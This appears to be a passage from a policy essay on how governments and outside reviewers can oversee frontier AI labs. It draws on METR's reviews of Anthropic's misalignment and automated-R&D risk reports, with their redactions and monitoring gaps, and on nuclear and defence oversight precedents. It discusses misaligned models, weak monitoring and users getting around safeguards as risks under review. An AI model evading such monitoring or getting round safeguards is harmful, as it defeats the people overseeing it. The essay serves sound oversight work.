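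Gyges is right about authority. An American nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter a plant, and the company cannot end inspections because it dislikes a report. Congress could give inspectors of AI labs the same right and require them to move between labs, as nuclear inspectors have traditionally moved between plants. Social ties between inspectors and labs will be harder to avoid while so few people understand the technology. Banbury's recruitment was very slow even though Huawei's equipment used fairly ordinary software, and an AI lab can offer the same experts much more money than a government can.

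### What METR learned from withheld material

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what outsiders can learn from non-public material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. The reviewers, working for METR under older terms, read Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not have the employee-like access that began in October. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but made no redactions.

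Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

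Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore judge Anthropic's argument and say that the public was getting too favourable a picture of the monitoring. They could not tell whether the examples in the report were typical, because the company had chosen them. If the risk is low only because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

METR had much wider access for its two assessments, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up this work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

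The public statement accurately summarised the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can also find mistakes with less access. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in May, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence about the model.

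### A technical authority without an agreed standard

An AI lab could copy the Navy's technical authority by letting only one office approve exceptions to the lab's safety rules. That office would have no responsibility for sales or release dates. Its head would need a fixed term, because otherwise the chief executive could bypass the office by dismissing its head.

But labs write their own rules and can rewrite them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that it had dropped commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. A technical authority has little to enforce if management can change a rule before it applies, though Amodei may well be right that nobody can write good rules years in advance.

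Labs could still copy the Navy's rule that missing evidence is enough to withhold approval, even without agreement on every standard. Suppose a lab must take extra precautions when AI doubles the speed of its research, and its best estimate of the speedup is 1.9 times, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 2.3. The lab would not have to act if the rule applied only when the best estimate exceeded two, but it would have to act at once if the rule required precautions unless the lab could show that the figure was below two. The second rule would sometimes cause needless delays, but it would give the lab a reason to measure more carefully.

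A technical authority in government could act earlier, before a model is trained. Belfield suggests that companies notify the government before the largest training runs, and eventually submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe. The amount of computing would determine which runs are covered, because nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. Companies might later need regulators' approval for each run, and then for each release. France's experience at Flamanville supports starting early, before rejection becomes too expensive, because a lab that has spent heavily on training a model will press hard to release it.

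Oversight based on computing power depends on how well computing power predicts danger. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with far less of it. The government would also need authority to block models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Calvin's criticisms, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have set an "enormously high bar" for federal officials to do so, while overriding many state laws.

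### Shares, vetoes and joint ownership

An ordinary shareholding in an AI lab would probably bring the government no more access than its stake in Intel did, and it would give officials a financial reason to avoid bans. A special share with a few specified vetoes would be more useful. It could let the government block a foreign takeover or the transfer of model weights to another country. Such decisions are rare, and officials can understand them without testing a model.

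A veto over releases would be harder to run, because a lab may release several versions in a few months and officials would need good tests to judge each one. The government could also misuse the power. A broad veto would have given the Pentagon another way to pressure Anthropic in 2026.

However, governments can gain control without owning shares. In his account of "soft nationalization", Deric Cheng predicts that the US government will take control of AI labs gradually, through a series of separate policies, instead of buying or seizing them. Events in 2026 fit this prediction quite well. Within a few months, the government used contract terms, an export order and "voluntary" testing to influence what labs could sell and to whom. This approach makes oversight difficult because no single law sets out what the government may do or gives a lab one place to appeal.

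Belfield proposes much more open government involvement, in which the United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership with AI companies and carry out the largest training runs together, at facilities with extensive security. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or to one state, and that access to advanced chips would persuade others to join. Because the governments would be running the project, they would not have to ask a lab for access.

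They would then be judging their own work. The Atomic Energy Commission hid bad test results when they threatened a programme it was promoting, even though it did not own the commercial reactors. Such a partnership would need an outside regulator with its own staff and the power to stop a training run. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, but it would not fully meet that need because it would promote AI research as well as develop safeguards.

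Other countries might also object. The United States' Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed international control of atomic energy. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A project led by the United States and open mainly to its allies would invite the same suspicion from China.

### A second supplier, possibly a public one

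The Air Force could suspend Boeing's rocket units in 2003 because Lockheed could launch most of the same satellites. Suspending a supplier would be easier in AI than in submarine building, because several companies already sell strong models and rivals catch up quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a government can wait a few months for a replacement, it can be strict with the leading company.

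A government can drop a lab's model only if its own systems can switch to another, and the Pentagon reportedly struggled to remove Claude from its most important systems. Agencies could require contractors to keep a second model working in every important system and to practise switching to it each year. This would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

Having a second lab to buy from helps less with dangers that all labs share. If users can get around the safeguards on every model, switching models does not make anyone safer. Competition can also make matters worse. For example, the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's restrictions by turning to companies that accepted looser terms. A government that wants competition to improve safety has to set a minimum standard for all suppliers.

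Sitaraman and Pascal, of Vanderbilt University, oppose relying on unregulated national champions and want the government to build its own AI capacity as well as regulate private companies. A public lab could be the second supplier and would also train experts who don't work for the firms they might later inspect. Naval Reactors showed how much it helps an overseer to employ hundreds of good engineers.

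The cost of a public lab depends on how close to the frontier it has to be. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a leading training run could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A public lab that stayed a year behind the frontier would cost far less. It could handle many government tasks and train inspectors, but it could not have replaced Mythos for the NSA officials who wanted the best available tool for finding software flaws. The public lab would also need outside inspection, for the same reason as Belfield's partnership.

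### Reviewers who cannot warn the public

Access to secret material usually comes with a promise to keep it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

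METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also made redactions visible in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

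Reviewers with security clearances might not be able to do even that. If the government classified their conclusion as well as their evidence, a reviewer who warned the public could go to prison. The warning might go only to an agency that wanted to use the model, and nobody outside could point out a mistake in the review. In a history of early nuclear policy that Hatz discusses, Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations. Secrecy may also protect less than officials hope, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

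Some secrecy is still necessary. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the lab fixes the problem. Banbury's engineers were right to keep the details of their most serious discovery from Huawei until British networks were safer. Such risks justify delaying a warning or leaving out the method, but not withholding the warning forever.

Congress could require a short public statement after every cleared review. It would name the model version, describe what the reviewers saw, and give their conclusion on a fixed scale. It would also state whether the withheld evidence made them more or less worried, and whether the lab or an agency had changed the text. Officials could postpone a statement while a lab fixed a flaw, but only up to a legal limit of perhaps 90 days. Reviewers should also be free to take the full evidence to the congressional intelligence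 committees and an inspector general without permission from the agency that employs them.

Attackers would learn from a bad rating that a weakness exists, but not where it is. A vague rating could give false comfort, as the early reports of Banbury's oversight board did, so the statement should also list what the reviewers tried and failed to verify.
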